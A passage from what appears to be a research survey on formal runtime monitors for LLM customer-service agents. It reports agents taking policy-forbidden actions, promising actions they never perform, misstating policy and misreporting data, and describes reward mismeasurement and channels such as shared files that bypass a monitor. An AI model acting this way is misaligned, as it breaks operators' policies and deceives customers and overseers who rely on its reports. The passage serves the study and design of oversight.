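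A protocol monitor would remove only some of these violations. The researchers examined all 131 airline conversations flagged as corrupt successes and classified the errors:

| Error | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes an action the policy forbids | 35% | 30% | 24% |
| says one thing and does another | 19% | 2% | 15% |
| misstates the policy | 30% | 48% | 26% |
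| misreports data | 5% | 17% | 28% |
| misunderstands or ignores the customer | 11% | 2% | 6% |

Forbidden actions account for a quarter to a third of the errors, and a monitor can block them if someone has written the policy as formal rules. The second kind of error includes promising a cancellation and never requesting it. A monitor could detect the missing call if the customer's confirmation were a recorded event. The other errors are mostly in what the agent tells the customer, so enforcing every rule about tool calls would still leave many corrupt successes.

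The final state can also mismeasure success. *Beyond Task Completion* found that τ-bench's simulated customer sometimes confirms an action and ends the conversation in the same message. The agent then has no chance to act, and the run may count as a success by accident. Training rewards have similar problems. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, an episode could earn a high reward even if no philosopher had eaten.

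### Mistaken rules

A monitor enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. Translating a written policy into formal rules can easily introduce mistakes, and evidence on how well language models do this is limited.

The rules Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Agent-C scored as well as the hand-written ones, although at least one was looser and others added unnecessary checks. Kamath and colleagues tested them only on ordinary retail tasks, without the adversarial customers who would be most likely to exploit a loose rule.

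The AgentPex paper compared ten extracted rules with the original prompts and found that nine were faithful, while the tenth omitted the condition under which it applied. With only ten rules checked, the true share of faithful rules could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. A missing condition matters more when a monitor enforces the rule. If a policy requires a second approval for refunds above 100 euros and the extracted rule omits the amount, an evaluation would produce false alarms, but a monitor in a live session would block every small refund until a second supervisor approved it.

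Another common difficulty is grounding, or linking the words of a sentence to the right symbols in the formula. *AgentLTL* cites VLTL-Bench, a benchmark for translating English into temporal logic, as evidence that this problem persists. For example, a translation of the refund policy could link "approval" to the `approve_refund` call instead of the supervisor's positive answer. *AgentLTL* avoids automatic translation by using rules written directly in terms of the tools, although a person writing them can also choose the wrong symbol.

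The effects of a mistaken rule depend on the direction of the error:

- If a rule is too strict, the agent fails at legitimate tasks. Customers complain, so the shop will probably notice.
- If a rule is too loose, forbidden calls go through and the monitor still reports full compliance. The shop may not notice until it loses money.
- If two rules contradict each other, some sessions can't finish correctly.

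Even a correctly translated rule can be unsuitable for enforcement. For example, τ²-bench bans writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in 128 of 140 conversations, so a monitor that enforced it would have intervened in 91% of them, usually to little benefit. A person reading the policy would probably treat this rule as less important than the identity check, but a monitor needs separate instructions for each rule.

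A shop can find many of these mistakes by running new rules on recorded sessions before enforcing them. A rule is too strict if it rejects a session that staff consider correct. To find rules that are too loose, the shop also needs traces that should fail, such as a payment after a refusal or a payment for the wrong proposal. Recordings of well-behaved agents may contain no such cases, so someone has to write them.

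### Channels outside the monitor

A monitor can enforce rules only on the channels it mediates. ContrAgent, for example, sits between the agent and its tools, and Xiao and colleagues define its guarantees over the events at that interface. If two agents can also exchange information through a shared file that the protocol doesn't mention, the monitor can't enforce rules about what they tell each other. A monitor also can't check steps hidden inside a component. In the project with the unlimited web searches, a monitor attached to the framework's tool calls would probably miss all the repeated searches, because the code that connects to the model handles them itself.

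Some channels pass through the monitor but carry content it can't interpret reliably, such as the customer messages that Concordat searches for a "yes".

The shop can stop important actions from bypassing the monitor. If only the monitor holds the credentials for the payment system, a refund requested through a command line or by another agent fails, even if nobody anticipated that route. Information is harder to contain because an agent allowed to write to customers or colleagues can include almost anything in its messages.
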